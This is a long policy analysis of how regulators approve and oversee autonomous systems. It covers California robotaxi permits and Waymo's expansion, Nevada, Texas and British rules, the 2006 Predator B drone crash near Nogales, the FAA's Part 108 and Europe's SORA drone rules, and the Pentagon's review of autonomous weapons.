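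Deaths are too rare for this kind of test. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a developer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. Sidley quotes research that puts the distance at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Driving that far in tests would amount to deployment. Even if a truck developer completed its 500,000 miles without a failure, it could only show with the same confidence that failures happen no more than once in about 167,000 miles.

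The DMV also no longer requires developers to report every time the software stops driving or a safety driver takes over, because many takeovers were routine or precautionary and revealed little about safety. Developers now report a takeover when a malfunction or degradation prevented the software from driving reliably. This gives them one less reason to discourage cautious safety drivers from intervening, but it may also hide mistakes by software that is working as designed. If a safety driver had steered around Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Uber might have argued that there was no malfunction to report.

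### Changes that need a new application

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that a developer may not make to a deployed vehicle without approval:

- a different autonomy level on the SAE scale;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one;
- a new geographic area;
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in certain weather;
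- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

For each application, the developer of a light vehicle must update its safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles. The DMV has in effect adopted the kind of fixed list that a former NRC official wanted after San Onofre, and most of the items are easy to check. The speed limit leaves the most room for interpretation. A car approved for 45 mph could go up to 60 mph on the same type of road without a new application, even though it would have 78% more kinetic energy. The developer cannot exceed that limit through a series of smaller increases, because the DMV measures each one from the approved speed.

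Fleet size and software updates are not on the list. Developers must even certify that they will update the software as necessary to improve safety. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a vehicle has autonomous functions that the developer did not disclose. That rule should cover a wholly new capability, but it would be less likely to cover a new version that performs the same functions differently.

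The company therefore gives the final approval for most software releases. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published its approach to approving releases in a 2025 paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Waymo treats each release as a decision about the risk that remains after testing. Reviewers judge the new version against several criteria, including how well it avoids collisions in tests and how many collisions Waymo predicts it will have.

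This internal approval comes before any permit, since every applicant to the DMV must certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the vehicles are safe. It also continues after the permit, when there may be no outside approval to follow. Waymo has the kind of internal review that Uber lacked in 2018, but its reviewers work for the same company as the people who want the release. Publishing the method helps outsiders know what to ask, but to check a particular decision they would also need the results for that release.

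### Powers after approval

A California deployment permit has no expiry date, so the DMV relies on monitoring and on its power to intervene. It can reduce a developer's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in each car again. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the developer has misrepresented safety information. The developer can ask for a hearing, but an immediate restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts the restriction once it is satisfied that the developer has dealt with the problem.

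These powers would have been useful against Cruise only once the DMV knew what had happened. The new rules make it somewhat easier for the DMV to find out. The department can suspend a company that does not answer a request for information, and since July 2026 police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV still hears about the incident from the company, but concealing it is riskier because the officer also knows about it.

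The requirement for data recorders does less to address the Cruise problem. A recorder must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's car dragged the woman after the collision. A recorder could therefore meet the requirement without storing data from the dragging, the most important part of the incident.

Cities have little say in the permit. The developer must tell them where and when its cars will operate, but does not need their consent. In an emergency, local officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, supported individual permits for everyone who supports the cars remotely, including assistants who advise a car without driving it. The final rules require a permit only for those who drive the cars remotely, although assistants must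 hold a driving licence.

### Waymo's expansion to 18 counties

In November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo to deploy its cars across a much larger part of California and to use a new vehicle, a minivan called the Ojai. Before it could charge for driverless rides there, Waymo needed the CPUC to approve a revised passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how passengers find the right car, contact support and get help in a dangerous situation. The CPUC requires a new plan when a change would "materially affect the approaches" in the old one.

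CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of this request and the three before it, which show that this one took much longer than the previous two expansions.

| Waymo's request | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before filing | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
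| Part of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of northern and southern California, and the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The CPUC suspended the 2026 request while its staff reviewed it. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* explains that such suspensions are common and do not affect a company's existing service. In February the suspension was due to last until 27 June. The CPUC later extended it to 25 September, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026), but the staff approved the request six weeks before then.

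Two bodies in San Diego protested. The city's transit agency feared that stalled Waymo cars would block buses and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power failure of December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there. A committee that advises the agency on taxis asked the CPUC to refuse the request.

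CPUC staff rejected both protests as outside their authority, because they could decide only whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's existing requirements. The DMV was responsible for safe driving, and competition and local control belonged in a separate policymaking process. This division is clear in law, but it left the transit agency without a good place to raise its concern about the trolleys. The DMV had approved San Diego more than two months before the CPUC invited protests, and the DMV's process gives cities notice but no vote.

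The issue still reached the CPUC in part. In January 2026 a judge in the policy process asked about the power failures, and Waymo (2026) filed answers. On 1 May the staff reviewing the expansion asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions and how it stops children from riding alone. Waymo replied two weeks later, describing its incident response teams, changes to operations and messages to riders. The staff found the reply "responsive" to their request, which is a weaker finding than that the procedures would work in another power failure.

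Waymo's California approval covers 18 counties, listed in Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Twelve of them are new, according to *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Waymo decides when to start in each place. It planned to open San Diego first while it continued to validate its technology in Sacramento, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*.

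For an expansion this large, the new mileage requirement can mean little testing in each place. The DMV approved Waymo's larger area before the April 2026 rules. Under those rules, 25,000 test miles spread evenly over twelve new counties would come to about 2,100 miles each. The developer must drive them "throughout" the intended area, but the rules set no minimum for each place.

### Nevada's fleet caps and the Texas authorisation

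Nevada, unlike California, limits how many cars a company may run. On 20 August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority approved three companies to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first twelve months, while Waymo and a third company, Aviari, may each run up to 1,000. The companies need the authority's approval before they change the area or conditions in which the cars operate. They may not serve the Las Vegas airport until the county's aviation department agrees.

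A cap on fleet size limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can cause. A test of 50,000 miles, California's threshold, has a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs on average once in 50,000 miles. If 5,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 500,000 miles, and that fault would appear about ten times a day.

The announcement gives no reason for setting Tesla's cap five times as high as Waymo's. Waymo was operating in more than ten major cities, and the Los Angeles Times described Tesla as still having safety and operational problems. Caps based on each company's record would probably have favoured Waymo. The caps may reflect what each company asked for, in which case they restrain the companies less than they appear to.

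The authority also does not test how the cars drive. Nevada relies instead on the company's self-certification to the state's motor vehicle department. The authority's conditions mostly concern the transport business, including insurance, inspection records, fares and crash reports. Its staff must verify that a company has met these conditions before issuing the permit.

Texas also relies heavily on the applicant's word. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before running driverless vehicles commercially. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe condition if the driving system fails, and must give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation, but Texas cities may not make their own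 rules for driverless vehicles.

This is more than Arizona had in 2018, because the state knows who is operating and can withdraw permission. But most of that power is useful only after something has gone wrong. A state that relies on self-certification needs especially good information about crashes and near misses, because it has examined little beforehand.

The same approach could spread to other states through federal law. When California published its rules, Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act. According to Sidley, the bill would bar states from restricting a driving system whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. Unless a federal agency examined the safety case, the manufacturer would be assessing its own system.

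### Britain's separate approvals

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility by role. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle makes journeys with nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee them and deal with problems such as breakdowns. One company may hold both roles and the duties of both.

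This would help to sort out a case like Uber's. The authorised entity would be responsible for the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path, and the operator for the decision about how many people should oversee the cars.

The act also sets a clearer standard than "unreasonable risk". The government must write safety principles intended to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Someone still has to decide how often a careful and competent driver crashes, and crash statistics do not identify such drivers.

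Two other provisions address weaknesses that Cruise exposed in California. Withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if a serious accident follows. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government can grant a separate passenger permit for taxi-like services, but only if the local taxi licensing authority consents. Such a rule would have given a veto to San Diego's transit agency, which regulates taxis.

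Most of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is still untested. It became law in May 2024 but needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring small commercial pilots forward to spring 2026, using the act's passenger permits, and put the full act into effect in the second half of 2027.

| Place | Main evidence before approval | Limit on fleet size at approval | Local say |
|---|---|---|---|
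| California | Test miles, safety case and passenger safety plan | No general cap | Notice; emergency exclusions |
| Nevada | Self-certification of vehicles; conditions on the business | Cap for the first twelve months | County controls airport access |
| Texas | Company's statements and emergency plan | No general cap | None |
| Britain, under the full act | Government assessment of the vehicle; separate operator licence | Depends on the permit | Consent for services like taxis |

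### The cost of waiting

The main argument against slow approval is that people are dangerous drivers. If robotaxis crash less often than the drivers they replace, each month of delay will lead to avoidable injuries. A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company's cars had driven more than 220 million miles autonomously, with an estimated 94% fewer collisions causing serious injuries. Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the 2026 expansion, as did organisations of blind people, who could then travel without depending on a driver.

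In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars onto the roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. The result depends partly on their assumption that the cars keep improving after deployment.

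One delayed permit does much less harm. If the CPUC's 198 days kept 1,000 cars off the road, and each would have driven 100 miles a day, together they would have driven about 20 million miles. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.24 deaths over that distance, so even perfect robotaxis would have saved less than one life on average. They would have prevented more injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

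Robotaxis that replaced a tenth of American driving would cover about 330 billion miles a year. Human drivers covering that distance would be involved in crashes that kill about 4,000 people. If robotaxis prevented most of those deaths, delaying the whole industry by a year would lead to thousands more deaths. But how soon robotaxis could reach that scale depends on more than approval, since companies also have to build the cars, map the streets and find customers.

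A slow permit leads to more deaths only if the company would otherwise have been ready to start. In 2026, Waymo applied to the CPUC 68 days after the DMV's decision, compared with about a week in 2024 and 2025. It was still validating its technology in Sacramento when the approval came. The delay in San Diego is harder to excuse, because Waymo was nearly ready there. The CPUC took 93 days to ask for more information and another 91 days after Waymo's reply to decide.

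Cities object to harms that Waymo's injury figures do not measure, such as a stalled car blocking a trolley or a fire engine without hitting anyone. A power failure can stop many robotaxis at once, so these harms do not occur at a steady rate like ordinary crashes. San Francisco had already complained in 2023 about cars getting in the way of emergency crews, and a low rate of serious collisions would not have resolved that complaint.

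Waymo's 94% safety figure is the company's own estimate, and it combines different cities, vehicles and software versions. It is good evidence for a modest expansion of the same service, but weaker evidence for the Ojai, and it is no reason to speed up a competitor's application. If regulators let every company expand as quickly as the one with the best record, the others would benefit from evidence they have not produced.

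Fast approval can also lead to a longer delay. Cruise lost its driverless permit less than three months after the CPUC let it expand, and never recovered as a robotaxi business. A smaller fleet might have had the same crash, but the expansion did not bring San Francisco the benefits its supporters expected.

Much of California's delay in 2026 did little to improve the evidence. The CPUC's review took six and a half months, but its staff made only one request for information, on two subjects, and Waymo answered it in two weeks. San Diego's transit agency would probably have gained more from the DMV asking Waymo about the city's trolley tracks before approving the area than it did from the CPUC's review.

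## Civil drones flown beyond the pilot's sight

A drone that loses contact with its operator has to come down somewhere, whereas a robotaxi can usually stop where it is. For this reason, the 2016 American rules known as Part 107 keep most commercial drones close to their pilots. The pilot or a chain of observers must be able to see the drone throughout the flight unless the FAA grants a waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. When the drone is out of sight, the crew depend on instruments, a radio link and whatever the drone can do by itself if the link fails. Regulators call this flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

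Government agencies had more freedom. In October 2005, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began flying a drone weighing up to 10,000 pounds along the Mexican border, and the agency approved much of the operation itself.

### The crash near Nogales

The drone was a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan. The Air Force flies armed versions, while CBP used its aircraft for surveillance. General Atomics built the Predator B and also flew and maintained it for CBP under contract.

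The crew sat at two nearly identical consoles in a ground station in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose function depended on the console's role. On the pilot's console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera operator's console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally stayed in the middle, which locked the setting.

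Early on 25 April 2006, the pilot's console froze. He switched control to the camera console, but he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which included matching the two consoles' levers first. The camera console's lever was in the middle position, so switching control cut off the engine's fuel. According to recorded data in the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), an engine warning came four seconds later, and all data were lost about two minutes after that. The warning tone was the same for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant a lost satellite connection.

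The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why, and came to believe the second console had frozen too. The technician turned off the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-link routine, in which it climbs to 15,000 feet and follows a preset route by itself until contact returns. With its engine stopped, the drone could only descend. To save its battery, it had already shut down the transponder that showed air traffic controllers its position and the satellite link it needed to restart the engine automatically. It glided out of its reserved airspace and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

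The crew responded to a lost link by giving the drone more autonomy, but the lost-link routine was designed for a drone with a working engine. The NTSB thought the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong.

### An operator that approved its own pilot

The pilot had flown 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. CBP normally approved a pilot after an Air Force representative had approved his training records, because CBP's own representative was still in training. General Atomics asked CBP's representative to approve this pilot before the Air Force had. The representative agreed verbally, on condition that an instructor be in the ground station whenever the pilot flew.

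On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a hangar building across the ramp, and the pilot had to call him by mobile phone. When the instructor reached the ground station, he said the controls were in the wrong position, but by then the drone was too low for the radio link. The condition might well have prevented the crash if anyone had enforced it. Ten days later, the Air Force representative refused to approve the pilot because he had not completed five training items, including handing over control on the ground and in the air. CBP had an independent check that would have kept this pilot from flying, but made an exception to it.

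The FAA had only limited authority over the operation because the aircraft belonged to a government agency, CBP. It still controlled access to the airspace and normally required the agency to certify that its aircraft was airworthy. CBP could not do this, so the FAA temporarily waived the requirement, citing national security and past experience with similar drones. Between September 2005 and April 2006, with the aircraft still uncertified, the corridor in which it could fly grew from 38 to 344 miles, although its radio link covered only 175 miles.

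The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concluded that CBP had to act as both regulator and operator, and lacked the means to regulate. The staff who oversaw General Atomics' maintenance had no expertise in engineering or maintenance. CBP also had no documented procedure requiring the contractor to find the cause of repeated faults.

The frozen consoles were one such fault. A log listed 16 lockups since mid-December, two of them shortly before the drone took off on its last flight. Staff usually restarted the console and carried on. That day, a technician swapped the main circuit boards between the two consoles, which may simply have moved the fault to the backup. In July 2004, switching consoles had also cut off the engine's fuel on a very similar aircraft that the Coast Guard operated, but that crew restarted the engine.

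The Predator B crashed on its 118th flight. By the rule of three, 117 flights without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about one in 39 flights. At five flights a week, a rate at that limit would mean a crash every eight weeks. The lockups were a much better warning because they happened often enough to count, like the engine shutdowns that the FAA uses for ETOPS, but CBP had not set a number of lockups at which it would stop flying.

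The NTSB named two probable causes, the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence, and listed CBP's inadequate surveillance of the programme as a factor. It made 17 recommendations to CBP, including having a backup pilot available and correcting the cause of the lockups. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists five more for the FAA, one of which would require all drone operators to report safety incidents within 30 days. NTSB chairman Mark Rosenker said the investigation had raised questions about "the different standards for manned and unmanned aircraft", according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007).

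CBP tightened its oversight after the crash, and the NTSB welcomed this. CBP treated the whole FAA authorisation as security-sensitive, and at its request the NTSB discussed some safety issues only in general terms in its letter to the agency. The NTSB's accident brief still listed many of the authorisation's conditions, including the permitted hours and altitudes. The pilot broke one of these conditions by not telling controllers which route the drone would follow if it lost its control link.

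### Permits and certificates under Part 108

Companies that wanted to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight had to ask the FAA for individual waivers and exemptions. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls this system a "patchwork" that made it hard to expand. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108. Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, from sites with controlled access, in areas the FAA had approved for each operator. The operator would have to tell the FAA roughly how many flights it planned each day and what its drones would do if they lost contact.

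The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of approval. A permit, which the FAA could issue quickly, would cover small, lower-risk operations. Larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which the FAA would issue only after a thorough review.

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet for package delivery | Up to 100 drones | Larger fleets |
| People below | Less densely populated areas | Denser areas as well |
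| What the operator needs | Compliance with limits on weight, fleet size and area | A safety management system, a training programme and a detailed assessment of ground risk |
| FAA oversight | Less | More, before and after approval |

The limit of 100 drones comes from a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, which also gives a limit of 25 for farming, surveying and public-interest work. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a delivery drone flying under a permit could weigh up to 55 pounds.

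The FAA would also sort the areas drones fly over into five categories by population density. Each higher category would bring tighter operating restrictions and require more safety technology, and drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. A delivery company could therefore start with a permit in a thinly populated area, but would need a certificate to move into dense neighbourhoods or operate more than 100 drones. Both limits are easy to check, and both mean the company needs a new approval before it puts many more people at risk.

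The FAA would ask for less proof of how the drone itself performs. Drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would test its design against standards that industry bodies write and the FAA accepts, then declare that the design complies. This resembles the self-certification that Nevada and Texas accept for driverless cars, although the FAA would decide which standards are acceptable and the manufacturer would have to keep its test data.

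A declaration is cheaper and faster than a certificate, and many drones are light enough to do much less damage than an airliner. But a declaration covers only the hazards that the standard includes or the manufacturer has thought of. When the Predator B's fuel valve closed, its consoles were working as General Atomics had designed them. A reviewer with no stake in the design would have been more likely to ask why one lever could do two such different jobs.

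Part 108 would give the FAA better information after approval. Operators would report each drone's flight hours, along with losses of control, unplanned landings and any flight that causes more than $500 in property damage. From these reports, the FAA could calculate failure rates and compare operators, as it does with engine shutdowns, though it would still rely on operators to report their own failures.

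Investigators could check an operator's records against another company's. Under the proposal, FAA-approved data services could help keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft, so a service would often have a record of where a drone had been. But an operator could also act as its own data service, in which case both sets of records would come from the same company.

### One coordinator, many drones

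An operator with a certificate would need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who watch the flights and intervene if necessary. None of them would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once. Uber made a similar decision on its own when it removed the second person from its test cars.

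A simple calculation shows what the FAA would have to consider. Suppose each drone needs help once in every ten hours of flight, and each problem takes the coordinator three minutes, or 0.05 hours. With *N* drones in the air, the coordinator is busy for this share of the time:

*N* × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005*N*

With 20 drones, the coordinator is busy 10% of the time, so one request in ten has to wait. With 100 drones, half of the requests have to wait. If each drone needed help only once in 100 hours, the same person could watch 200 drones with the same 10% chance of a delay. Better software can therefore justify a larger fleet for each coordinator, even if the autonomy level stays the same.

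The calculation assumes that drones need help at unrelated times. A sudden storm or a failed radio mast could affect all of them at once, and no realistic number of coordinators could deal with each drone in turn. The NTSB observed that at Nogales, an emergency with one aircraft overloaded one pilot. An operator that wants to fly 100 drones should therefore have to show what the other 99 will do while the coordinator helps one.

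### Who gives way

The most contested provision of Part 108 concerns right of way between drones and low-flying crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, usually through ADS-B Out. Aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones in many places. The exceptions include aircraft that are taking off or landing, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or above the most densely populated category of land (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*).

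These exceptions leave out much of the countryside, where crop-spraying pilots work close to the ground. The National Agricultural Aviation Association complained in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". More than half of the comments in the first round addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

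If a drone cannot detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, it cannot reliably give way to it, so the proposal gives that duty to the other pilot. But a pilot flying a few feet above a field is also badly placed to spot a small drone. Some participants in the FAA's discussions with manufacturers suggested portable transmitters, which would let drones detect these aircraft. The pilots would then have to carry extra equipment to accommodate deliveries they may not use. An authoriser could ask the drone companies to pay for it, since they would benefit from using the airspace.

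### No final rule yet

Congress ordered the FAA in 2024 to propose a rule within four months and issue the final rule within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year late, which made the final rule due by 7 December 2026. President Trump had set an earlier deadline of 1 February 2026, but in January the FAA reopened the comment period to ask about right of way and aircraft detection.

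The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) notes that the rule's contents were not public at that point. The review was still under way when AVweb published *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. That article also mentions that Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

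The final rule may differ little from the proposal. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry meeting that what the public had already seen was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He said the department had taken its time because it did not want to tie operators to one technology. Keller Cliffton, chief executive of the delivery company Zipline, argued at the same event that investors need to know what the rules will be. Drone companies and crop-sprayers will not know whether the right-of-way provisions have survived until the FAA publishes the text.

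### Ground risk, air risk and the European assurance level

European regulators ask an operator to calculate the risk of its own flights and provide proof in proportion to that risk. The method, called Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sets out the current version. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on using it under European law in its *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

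The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A larger, faster drone endangers a wider area when it falls. The operator can then subtract points for measures that protect people on the ground. *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, an online calculator from CAA Norway, the country's aviation authority, takes off one point if the drone could not break through the roof of an ordinary house, because most people indoors would be safe. A device that softens the impact, such as a parachute, takes off one or two points, depending on how well it works and how well the operator can prove it.

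The next step is to assign an air risk class, from *a* to *d*, based on how often the drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. The two classes together determine which of SORA's six assurance levels, SAIL I to VI, applies. Each level has a list of safety objectives for areas such as maintenance, crew training and drone design. The operator must also show that the drone will stay inside its approved area, since a drone flying over empty fields can stray into a nearby village.

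### A delivery drone moves from fields to a suburb

A hypothetical delivery drone has a wingspan of two metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second (67 mph). It flies below 400 feet, outside controlled airspace. Its operator first delivers to farms and later wants to serve a suburb.

| Step | Over fields | Over a suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 30 | 3,000 |
| Ground risk class for this size and speed | 4 | 6 |
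| After one point off for people indoors | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class | b (low) | c (medium) |
| Assurance level | II | IV |

The ground risk class rises by one for each tenfold increase in density, so a hundredfold increase adds two. A short formula explains why the assurance level rises as well. If the drone falls out of control *f* times per flight hour, endangers an area *A* each time, and flies over *D* people per unit of area, of whom a share *u* are unprotected, the expected number of people it hits per hour is:

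*f* × *A* × *D* × *u*

Moving to the suburb multiplies *D* by 100, so the operator has to make *f* 100 times smaller to keep the risk the same. JARUS associates level II with about one loss of control in 100 flight hours and level IV with about one in 10,000, which is the same hundredfold difference.

The operator would need 300 hours without a loss of control to support the first rate and 30,000 hours to support the second, by the rule of three. Twenty drones each flying five hours a day would reach 300 hours in three days and 30,000 hours in 300 days. Hours flown over fields would only partly count as evidence for flights over a suburb, where there may be new causes of failure, such as radio interference between buildings.

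The operator may prefer to add a parachute to reduce the consequences of a crash. If the parachute lowers the suburban ground risk class by one point, from 5 to 4, the assurance level stays at IV, because air risk class *c* requires level IV even if the ground risk is low. The level falls to III only if the operator also avoids busy airspace and persuades the authority that its air risk class is *b*. With class *b* and a parachute that lowers the ground risk by two points, the level would fall to II, the same as over the fields.

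This gives the operator a useful choice, but also a reason to claim every available point. If the parachute fails, people in the suburb are protected only by a level of reliability that JARUS considered adequate for farmland. SORA partly deals with this problem by requiring stronger proof for the second point.

Choosing the population figure also involves judgement. In September 2025, EASA published *Guidelines on static population density data* for this choice. Even an accurate static map of where people live can miss a temporary crowd, such as one at a football match.

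### From a declaration to an outside check

SORA separates how much safety a measure provides, which it calls integrity, from how the operator proves it, which it calls assurance. JARUS's *Annex E* (2024) sets the criteria for both. The proof comes in three grades:

- at the low grade, the operator declares that it has met the objective;
- at the medium grade, it supplies evidence, such as test results or records;
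- at the high grade, a competent third party examines the evidence and accepts it.

The grade required for crew training rises with the assurance level. At level II, for the drone over the fields, the operator only has to declare that its crew is trained. At level IV, for the drone over the suburb, it must provide evidence of the training, and at level V a third party must validate it. CBP's approval of the Predator B pilot was closest to the low grade. The Air Force representative's review of his training record, which identified the missing modules only after the crash, was closer to the high grade.

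In the scheme that EASA (2023) describes, the third party does the assessment and the national authority grants the authorisation. The authority may do the assessment itself or choose another body to do it, so the operator does not choose its own assessor for the riskiest flights.

Operators first classify their own flights, but unlike the NRC under 50.59, the authority sees every application, including the calculation, before the flights begin. An authority can also look more closely at an operator it has reason to doubt. JARUS lets the authority decide how closely to look, based on its view of the applicant's ability.

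Some respondents to an EASA consultation said that the proof required rose too steeply between levels IV and V, especially for safety analysis and for how developers build and check the software. EASA made no fundamental change, saying that flights at level V carry a higher risk. A steep increase gives operators a strong reason to stay at the lower level. The suburban drone would be at level V without the one-point reduction for people indoors, so the authority has good reason to examine that reduction carefully.

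The American and European approaches differ most in how they treat the drone. Under Part 108, a delivery company moving from farmland to a dense suburb would face a much stricter review of its organisation, but the FAA would still accept the manufacturer's declaration for the design. Under SORA, the design would also need stronger proof, and eventually an outside check. The European approach is slower and costs more, particularly for a small manufacturer, but it is more likely to catch a fault like the Predator B's lever, which even a well-run operator might not notice until someone had to switch consoles quickly.

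## Autonomous weapons: the Pentagon's senior review

Civil aviation authorities decide where drones may fly, but in the United States the Department of Defense decides whether an armed drone may choose what to attack. The department also buys and uses these weapons. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapons enter operational use. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to revise the directive.

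### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated they are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is also operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find possible targets, rank them and time the shot.

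On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, a weapon that proposes a target and waits for approval is at level 5 for target selection. One that attacks unless the operator stops it is close to level 6.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. An operator can therefore send a semi-autonomous drone against one column of tanks and let it choose among them. A drone that attacks any tank of a given model it finds is autonomous.

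The definition covers some old weapons with simple software. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets it, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles, so a surveillance drone could become fully autonomous without this review. Arming it would bring it under the directive.

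Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service notes that this does not require a person to control the weapon manually. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

### Who signs

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each stage. Two of them sign both times.

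| Official | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Signs | Signs |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Signs | |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | | Signs |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Signs | Signs |

Before development, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. They must verify, for example, that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area the commander intends or, if it can't, will stop the attack or get further input from the operator. They also check how the design and the planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

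Before the Pentagon fields a weapon, the senior reviewers examine how it performed in tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to deceive or disable it. The department must have trained the operators, completed a legal review and arranged to monitor the weapon in service. It must also have shown that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The Department of Defense directive sets no maximum rate of attacks on unintended targets, although it has the under secretary for research oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The officials must decide whether the tests give "sufficient confidence". This leaves them more discretion than the FAA has under ETOPS, where measured engine shutdown rates guide the decision. But it would be hard to set a single acceptable error rate for weapons as different as a missile interceptor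 and a drone that hunts tanks.

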